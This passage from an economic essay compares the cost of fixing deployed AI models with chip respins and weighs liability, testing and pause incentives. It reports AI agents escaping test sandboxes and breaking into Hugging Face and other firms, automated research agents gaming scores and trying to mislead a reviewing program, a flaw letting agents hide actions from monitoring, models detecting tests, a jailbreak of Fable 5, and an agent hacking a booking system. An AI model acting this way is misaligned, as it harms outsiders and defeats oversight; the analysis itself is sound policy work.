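The patched model did at least as well as the safer one in every row except the one for toxicity in Llama-3-8B. In a further test, it resisted all the jailbreaks. In a test of gender bias, the share of Llama-2-7B's sentences that contained gendered words fell from 29% to 1%.

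The perfect scores on harmful requests are limited evidence that the patches work well, because a model that refused everything would get them too. Arif and colleagues measured general knowledge after applying the toxicity patches, but did not report doing so for the patches against harmful requests. All the models are small and old by 2026 standards.

The researchers compared the patch with the earlier safety training that had produced the safer version of Llama-2-7B. That training took about 96 GPU-hours, which is four graphics processors (GPUs) running for a day, while the patch took about 1.7 GPU-hours, a 56-fold reduction. But the patch learned from the model that the earlier training had produced. A developer without a safer model must first train one or borrow another company's, which also worked in these experiments.

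The patch also used 1,079 training examples, compared with 24,576 for the earlier run. Arif and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a more conventional add-on, on the same data as the patch. Training took 2.3 hours, and the adapter reduced toxicity slightly more than the patch did. Most of the 56-fold saving therefore seems to come from using less data, not from the patch's design.

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the longer run costs $288 and the patch about $5. A hardware engineer on the salary in the respin example earns $288 in less than two and a half hours. For small models, most of the cost of post-training is paying people to decide what to change and to check the result.

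AI agents may soon do much of that work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents searching for training methods to reduce ten common faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. At about $4 an hour per agent, the agents cost at most $960 for each fault. Roughly 150 attempts would take another 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at the assumed price, excluding testing. Human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

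The same study included a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable Anthropic model, prepared the training data, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, while older published training pipelines used hundreds of thousands or more. On simulated conversations designed to expose all ten faults, the resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training.

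This suggests that post-training a leading model can be fast, though the early version had already received some safety training. The score also covers only the ten faults the agent was trying to reduce. Two of the three researchers had ties to Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that such repairs are practical.

### A new main training run

Post-training may leave much of what the model learned in its main training run in place. If the fault lies in that knowledge or those abilities, the most thorough fix is to train a new model on different data.

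Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish the cost of their main training runs, so outsiders usually estimate it from the number of processors, the length of the run and the price of computing. In a hypothetical example, a run that uses 20,000 GPUs for 90 days at $3 per GPU-hour takes 43.2 million GPU-hours and costs about $130 million, more than three times the highest estimate for a mask set. This total excludes staff, failed experiments and the post-training that a new model also needs.

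A developer is unlikely to start a full training run just to correct one fault. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that full retraining is too slow for correcting deployed models. Developers can patch the current model and leave any deeper correction to the next one, which they were going to train anyway. Intel similarly planned from the start to revise the Pentium 4 after its first tape-out. Leaving the deeper correction to the next model adds little to training costs, but users may have only a partly repaired model for months.

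The next table compares these fixes with the earlier example of a full respin at 7 nm.

| Fix | What changes | Time | Cost | Faults it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | the version on the servers | about a day for GPT-4o | staff time and the lost improvements | those that an older version lacks |
| New instructions | text the model reads first | hours | staff time | behaviour that the model can change when told to |
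| Filter | a separate program | quick if it exists, longer if not | computing on every request, wrongly blocked requests | harm that the filter can recognise |
| More post-training | the weights, or a small add-on | hours to days, plus testing | about $5 to $1,200 of computing for the small models above | behaviour that the training examples cover |
| New main training run | all the weights | months | $130 million in the invented example | knowledge and abilities as well as behaviour |
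| Full respin | masks and silicon | 4 months | $34.6 million, including lost sales | faults in the design |

An AI developer can usually try several cheap fixes before resorting to an expensive one. A chip company can also try software workarounds first, but it has fewer options.

### How complete is the repair?

A new mask can remove a fault completely. Once Intel corrected the Pentium's division table, the new chips no longer made that error. Training an AI model usually makes a fault rarer, and the developer has to estimate from tests how much rarer.

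Chen and colleagues measured their repairs by how much of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, a model that improves from 60% to 70% on a test closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

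For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents hadn't seen. The methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the faulty behaviour in almost all simulated conversations with an AI auditor. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a developer that repairs a model against a single known failure may fix little else.

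The improvements were also partial. Chen and colleagues write that their agents mitigated all ten faults, by which they mean that the faults became less common. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's safety training, still scored well below perfect in the simulated conversations.

### Can one repair undo another?

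Training a model to behave better in one way can make it worse in another. Arif and colleagues found hardly any loss of general knowledge in the two Llama models, but Aya-23-8B's score on a standard exam fell from 49.4% to 44.0% after the toxicity patch. Chen and colleagues could guard against such losses only in the abilities they tested. They rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. When they repaired all ten faults together, they also rejected methods that significantly worsened any of the ten or made the model refuse more harmless requests.

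Earlier repairs can also weaken when developers add new ones. Arif and colleagues patched Llama-2-7B first against toxicity, then against gender bias and finally against harmful requests. The unpatched model gave at least one toxic reply to every prompt, and the first patch reduced that to 43% of prompts. Training the same patch against bias raised the figure to 58%, even though the researchers mixed old examples into the new training. After the third round, the model handled 94% of the harmful requests safely, but the toxicity figure had risen to 85%, so most of the first repair's effect was lost.

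Using the three patches together but keeping them separate was worse, with toxic replies to 93% of prompts. Averaging them raised this to 99%, almost the same as having no patch. These results are hard to reconcile with Arif and colleagues' conclusion that separate patches can simply be joined to cover several faults. Larger models and better training methods may retain more, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive further training.

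Majumdar and Chavan show mathematically why lasting repairs matter. They assume that there are N possible attacks and that, in each round of testing, every attack still open has at least a probability ε of being found. Every attack that testers find gets an effective repair, and no later change undoes it. The chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is then at most

N × (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having closed them all. If the chance is 0.01%, it takes about 99,000 rounds.

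The result depends on repairs lasting, and in the experiment with three patches they didn't. A developer in that position could keep testing and repairing forever without fixing every vulnerability. The number of possible attacks also grows as models accept longer inputs and use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that a developer may then eventually block each particular attack but always remain vulnerable to some other one.

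A fault can also return when a developer changes the model for unrelated reasons. GPT-4o's sycophancy was partly such a case, since it had been limited in earlier versions. Software companies guard against this by rerunning the tests for every old bug before each release. An AI developer can do the same, but only for faults it knows how to test for.

### Would anyone notice a rare fault?

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If 500 million users each have one conversation a week, the fault occurs about 500 times a week.

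To be 95% confident after the repair that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million test conversations without a failure. This may be affordable for short conversations if AI models play the users. But Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so each test for them takes days too.

They also point out that new or rare faults often have no benchmark, so their agents would have no score to improve. Their results are therefore best read as evidence about faults that people already know how to measure.

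*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious worry about letting AI do this work. It argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The developer would then believe it had repaired the model when it hadn't.

Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by judging methods by tests chosen in advance. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few cases it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating affected the methods they reported, but their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

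### Repairing the model and undoing the harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion.

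According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also copied private test data into a public dataset and gained control of an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. OpenAI could cut off access to the model afterwards, but that didn't make the copied data private again or help Hugging Face determine which of its systems it could still trust.

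Hugging Face had to start dealing with the damage from the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents had caused it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

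Besides correcting a model, OpenAI had to delay training, move staff to security and safety work, tighten its research systems and bring in outside firms, including CrowdStrike. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the inquiry led to a 37-page report by OpenAI, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote 91 pages on the events of a single week.

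OpenAI says its response came at "significant cost" and delayed its most advanced research, but gives no dollar figure. Leaving the 20,000 GPUs from the earlier example idle for two weeks would waste about $20 million. A company would try to find other work for them, so the loss could be smaller. Still, in the earlier calculation, checking saved money once a late fix cost more than $11.1 million. The assumption that an AI developer can fix a serious fault for $2 million doesn't hold for every fault.

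An earlier repair had failed. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after agents disrupted one of its internal services. It rebuilt the service, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened access. OpenAI's timeline puts the agents back on the internet on 8 July, the same date as the rebuild. The company had closed the routes it knew about, but the models still tended to look for ways out and found another.

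Even earlier, in late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents getting forbidden access to the internet, but the people who handled the July incident didn't understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI hadn't been monitoring these tests at all, and it reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

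Majumdar and Chavan separate spending on finding holes before an attack from spending on repairs after one. In their model, faster repair can shorten an intrusion without making it less likely. It can also discourage attackers, because they gain less from a shorter intrusion. This deterrence helps against criminals who weigh the effort of an attack against the reward, but faster repair does not prevent damage in the first few minutes.

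GPT-4o is a milder example. OpenAI restored the old model within days, but some users may already have left a job or quarrelled with a relative after the model encouraged them. OpenAI can't take back that advice, and it may never learn how many people followed it.

### Weights that anyone can download

All the quick fixes require the developer to control the servers. But some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. Paul Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, said of the GPT-4o episode that nobody could have rolled back an open model. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but can't delete or change the copies they already have.

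Published weights are harder to recall than a chip because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost, and the developer may not know who has them. Intel could exchange each faulty Pentium for a new one, and the number of faulty chips could only fall. OpenAI could restrict access to its research model because it still controlled the weights.

A small patch makes it easier for willing users to correct their copies. The patch from Arif and colleagues is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the full Llama-2-7B model, so a company could send it to customers with slow connections or to models running on phones. But users have to install the patch and can remove it at any time, so someone who wants the model to help with fraud will leave it off.

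Users can also change the weights themselves. Majumdar and Chavan cite research by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can disrupt a model's safety training. Safeguards may therefore disappear from some copies of a published model even if the developer made no mistake before release. For a fault that could seriously harm outsiders, publishing the weights is much like a tape-out, except that the developer cannot later pay to get a corrected version to everyone.

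## What already makes AI developers check before release?

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a new model, and Anthropic postponed a training run and some releases. These decisions suggest that AI developers are already under some pressure to check, since without any you would expect them to test little and hold nothing back. Developers publish little about how much they normally check, so it is easier to see what made them stop than how careful they were beforehand.

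### How much testing do developers do?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of attempts to get around the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its release in June 2026. Anthropic's staff, the US and British governments and several private organisations shared the work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the total was probably between one and five person-years. Intel's engineers spent about twenty person-years proving one part of the Core i7 correct, but the Fable 5 figure leaves out every other kind of test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, but gives neither number.

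No leading developer seems to publish the number of days it spends testing each model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to test a model. They often share one connection to the model, and a cap on requests stops them from running large tests before the launch. Good tests are also getting more expensive. EquiStamp, which develops tests, received a request for a harder test of hacking skills. To build it, EquiStamp would have to buy details of unpublished security flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had tested a model.

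Developers give outsiders this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he blames this for the short testing periods and limited access. He also said that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them. A model that detects a test may behave well during it and badly afterwards, which lowers k, the measure of how well checks work.

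Some testers have since gained much better access. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them "employee-like access" to its models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research also carried out a pilot review at OpenAI and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

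No leading developer seems to have disclosed what share of its staff, money or computing goes to safety checks, either. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, says only that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Much of that work is research or computer security, so these figures don't show how many people test a model before release.

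The only percentage for AI companies' spending on safety testing is an outsider's estimate. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an undated essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, puts it at "low single-digit percentages" of their investment, compared with 50–90% of research and development costs at drug companies. The AI estimate is based on unnamed industry insiders and on ChatGPT, which, according to the essay, cost an estimated $100 million, with only a trivial amount spent on safety. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so its budget is weak evidence of how developers work now.

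The two percentages also measure different things. In the essay's breakdown of a $1 billion drug, clinical trials cost $335 million and failed candidates $330 million. But trials test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, and companies abandon many candidates because the drugs don't work. The low estimate for AI developers appears to leave out their many tests of how well a model performs. AI companies probably spend a much smaller share on safety than drug companies, but these figures can't show how much smaller.

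The same essay illustrates what testing to the standard of a drug trial would involve. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from its model, a developer would need to see about 3,000 independent attempts fail. At $1 million each, the attempts would cost $3 billion. Current assessments typically use teams of three to ten experts.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

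Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later the US government used its powers over exports to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

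The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software security flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including a competitor's, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The technical fix took less than three weeks, but Anthropic also needed the government's agreement before it could redeploy the model.

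More checking might not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic had already tested the safeguards at length, and had said at launch that people would probably find ways around them. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases by leading developers. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the government would have suspended a careful developer's model as readily as a careless one's, the threat of suspension gives developers little reason to be careful.

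The suspension led Anthropic to promise more outside checking. It said it would give the government expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and would let officials test the safeguards before a broad release.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has paused training after incidents during development. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

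OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, a check it could have run before the incident. The agents found unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

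OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, but this time concerns inside the company stopped the launch before any customer had used the model.

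During Anthropic's security tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic then suspended some of its pre-release security tests and paused its riskier training environments. Stopping a dangerous test protects outsiders, but Anthropic knows less about its next model until it has a safer test.

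Google and Meta had similar incidents during tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and according to KTVU, Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a dangerous model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a developer that checks only in the weeks before a launch is checking too late.

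In November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the main training run of its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It did not attribute the delay to an incident, and it may wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety. Johnson also reports that Anthropic separately paused the general release of some new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

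Part of the November delay protects Anthropic itself, which wants to make its weights harder to steal. Mathur describes new, highly restricted computing clusters built for that purpose. A developer has good reason to guard its most valuable property even if it never pays for harm to anyone else.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating the industry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The investigation may end without a penalty, so developers don't yet know what it will cost them beyond lawyers and staff time.

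### Customers, investors and recruits

Business customers want a model that stays available. In *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, the law firm Steptoe concluded from Fable 5's suspension that a firm should not let anything critical depend on a single model. If customers follow this advice, a developer whose model goes offline will lose some of their business to competitors. Anthropic has a lot of this business to lose. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test (2026)* reports that more than half of the 500 largest US companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September.

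The same customers also object to some safeguards. Many users complained that Fable 5 blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and admits that this policy has "real costs" with customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against competitors in the third quarter. Customers therefore reward checks that keep a service reliable more than checks that protect outsiders from misuse by other customers.

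The evidence on investor pressure is mixed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its public mission, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. But Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay, according to WPXI. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, so this doesn't show that investors like delays, though it weakens the argument that they always punish them. Investors also have limited power to overrule the management, since a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

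Amodei says that responsible practices also help with hiring. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise such practices mainly because they want the job.

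### What does a month's delay cost?

Developers that wait risk falling behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of the leading models' capabilities. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on that index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. A six-week delay can therefore use up most of a typical lead. WPXI reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

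Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a late release costs. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, or growth of about 13% a month. If all this growth came from new models, releasing one a month late would cost about $740 million in revenue, while older models would still bring in the rest.

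Anthropic would also save the cost of serving the extra customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of the year. If the same share applies to the lost sales, 45% of them would have been gross profit.

| Assumption | Revenue lost | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| New models bring half the growth, and customers wait | $370 million | $170 million |
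| New models bring all the growth, and customers wait | $740 million | $330 million |
| New models bring all the growth, and the lost business stays with a competitor for six months | $4.4 billion | $2.0 billion |

The gross profit figures may be too low, because part of the computing bill pays for training and would not rise with sales. It is also unclear how long customers stay away. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within months but that customers find it hard to switch once they have built a model into their work. This difficulty helps Anthropic keep its existing customers during a short delay, but it also makes it harder to win back customers who choose a competitor in the meantime.

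Payments for computing belong in this estimate only if the computers stand idle. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once it receives all the capacity it has ordered. Anthropic will owe this whether or not a model is late, and it can use the computers for customers or research during a delay.

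On the middle assumption, each week's delay costs about $77 million. If another week of tests has a 10% chance of catching a serious fault, the week is worth its cost only if that fault would cost the developer more than $770 million. On the same assumption, Fable 5's 18 days offline cost Anthropic roughly $200 million, and probably less, because its business was smaller in June. The risk of another suspension like that wouldn't justify the extra week by itself.

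Anthropic can still afford to wait, while a start-up with a broken 7 nm chip has far less choice. Waiting six weeks would cost Anthropic about $460 million on these figures, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June.

Competition has nevertheless changed Anthropic's written policy. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that a new version of the policy in February 2026 replaced this promise with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because leads last about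 seven weeks, that condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing much of the time.

Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else, so competition evidently doesn't rule out every delay. But such pauses are voluntary, and a company can decide against them.

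### How these costs compare with a respin bill

A respin bill is certain, prompt and hard to waive, and the company that chose to tape out pays it. The costs AI developers face vary widely in how far they share these properties.

| Cost | Certain? | Prompt? | Hard to waive? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by waiting | almost | yes | yes | yes |
| Government suspension | no | three days after launch for Fable 5 | yes, for the developer | yes, along with its customers |
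| Pause after an incident | no | only if someone notices | no | yes |
| Shelving a release | only if tests find a fault and managers act | yes | no | yes |
| FTC investigation | no | no | yes, for the developer | yes, if there is a penalty |
| Customers leaving | no | varies | yes | yes |

Of the costs AI developers face, lost sales are the most like a respin bill, but they push developers to release sooner. Each week that testing delays a launch costs money, whether or not the tests find anything. The costs of releasing a faulty model depend on whether the fault causes trouble, whether someone notices, and whether a government, a customer or the developer decides to act.

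Developers impose most pauses on themselves. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". OpenAI's managers could have resumed training a week earlier in September, with no factory or mask maker to stop them.

Developers knew about competition and lost sales before each decision, but learned about many of the consequences of going ahead only afterwards. Anthropic could hardly have planned in May for an order to switch off a model three days after its launch. OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face incident, but acted on the full consequences only after it happened. Such consequences could do little to encourage checking before anyone had seen them.

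They can influence later decisions. Anthropic's October prospectus has more than 90 pages on risks, including lawsuits over harm and new models that arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that now sees a one-in-ten chance of a $200 million suspension should add $20 million to L, the cost of a late fix. That is only about a quarter of the cost of a week's delay under the middle assumption.

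The incidents may also have a larger effect than this arithmetic suggests. Intel's fear of another Pentium recall still influenced its checks seven years later. It is too early to know whether the events of 2026 will influence AI developers for as long. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures, including the November delay, as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

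## Could liability, insurance or fines replace the respin bill?

The costs that made AI developers pause in 2026 were mostly unpredictable or self-imposed. Governments could add a more dependable cost by making developers pay when a model causes harm, which would raise L, the developer's own cost of a late fix. But court awards, insurance premiums, fines and forfeited deposits differ greatly in how likely the developer is to pay, and when.

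### Negligence and strict liability

Liability lets people who are harmed sue for compensation, so it moves external harm into L. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was.

In theory, strict liability and negligence can lead to the same amount of checking. For the earlier AI product, with a $2 million patch and $1 billion of external harm, a strictly liable developer spends $45 million on checks. Under negligence, the developer spends the same if the court regards $45 million as reasonable care, because spending less would expose it to liability for the full $1 billion. But if the court accepts an industry habit of spending $10 million, the developer stops there, leaving a 33% chance of the harm, all of which would fall on the victims.

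American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. This was common at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. An AI developer could therefore lose a case even if it tests as much as its competitors do. The paper adds that voluntary standards can influence what a court considers reasonable.

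Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI. Ramakrishnan favours negligence because it is flexible and takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to others. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability, partly because courts then don't have to decide how much testing is reasonable in a highly technical field. He also argues that negligence requires only established precautions, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better ones. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes applying strict liability by putting advanced AI in the legal category that covers activities such as blasting with explosives.

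### Proving who caused the harm

Under either rule, victims have to show that the developer's model caused the harm. A fraud victim may not know that the fraudster used AI, let alone which model. If only one claim in five succeeds, a strictly liable developer in the example has an L of 202. It spends $29 million on checks instead of $45 million, and the chance of the harm rises from 1% to 5%. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding successful claimants five times their losses, but they would need to know how many victims never sue.

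Several companies may also share the blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A court might divide responsibility here between the user, the company that set up the agent, the cloud provider and the model's developer. If the model's weights are public, the developer may never have dealt with the others.

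Some harm is too indirect for any court to trace. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model that Chinese laboratories learn from. A competitor then rushes to stay ahead and releases something harmful. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold the first company liable.

### Current law and cases

Most liability for accidents in the United States rests on negligence. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops companies from using the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Kierans and colleagues note that a proposed EU AI Liability Directive was dropped in early 2025. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and doesn't require proof of negligence, but only individuals can claim.

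Several American lawsuits are testing how far existing law applies to AI developers. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, claiming that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's fatal overdose and another by the state of Florida.

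The families' cases concern harm to users, while the break-ins during security tests harmed outsiders who had never chosen the product. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that these incidents, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have left lawyers unsure who is responsible when an AI system acts without direct human oversight. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether a company could face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, when its own AI agent does the hacking. Until courts answer such questions, a developer can only guess how much liability adds to L.

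A legislature can also remove liability. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises a proposal by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who later announced his move to OpenAI in *That Untravell'd World* (2026). Under the proposal, private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that meet their standards. Certified developers would not be liable when other people misuse their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In the calculation, L for misuse would fall back to the $2 million cost of the patch, so any checking would have to come from the certifiers.

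### When the harm is larger than the company

Ball also gave an example of how a company's assets limit what victims can recover through liability, which Baker (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*. In the example, someone uses a model released by Anthropic for a cyberattack costing $5 trillion. Anthropic was then worth $800 billion, so a lawsuit would bankrupt it long before the victims recovered their losses. Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent such catastrophes if prevention costs them significant money now.

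Baker replies that the incentive exists but is too small. He assumes that a claim for half the company's value, $400 billion, would put it out of business, so any larger claim costs it the same. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million.

His model turns out to use the same exponential curve as the earlier calculation, with k at about 0.115. The company spends $13.3 million on prevention, whereas the best amount for society is $35.2 million. The missing $22 million makes a large difference. It leaves an expected harm of $109 million instead of $8.7 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which seems to include the company's spending.)

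A more valuable company has more to lose. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, and with Baker's other assumptions unchanged, Anthropic would spend $18.7 million and leave $58 million of expected harm. A start-up worth $100 million would have an expected loss of $5,000, so it would have no reason to check for this risk.

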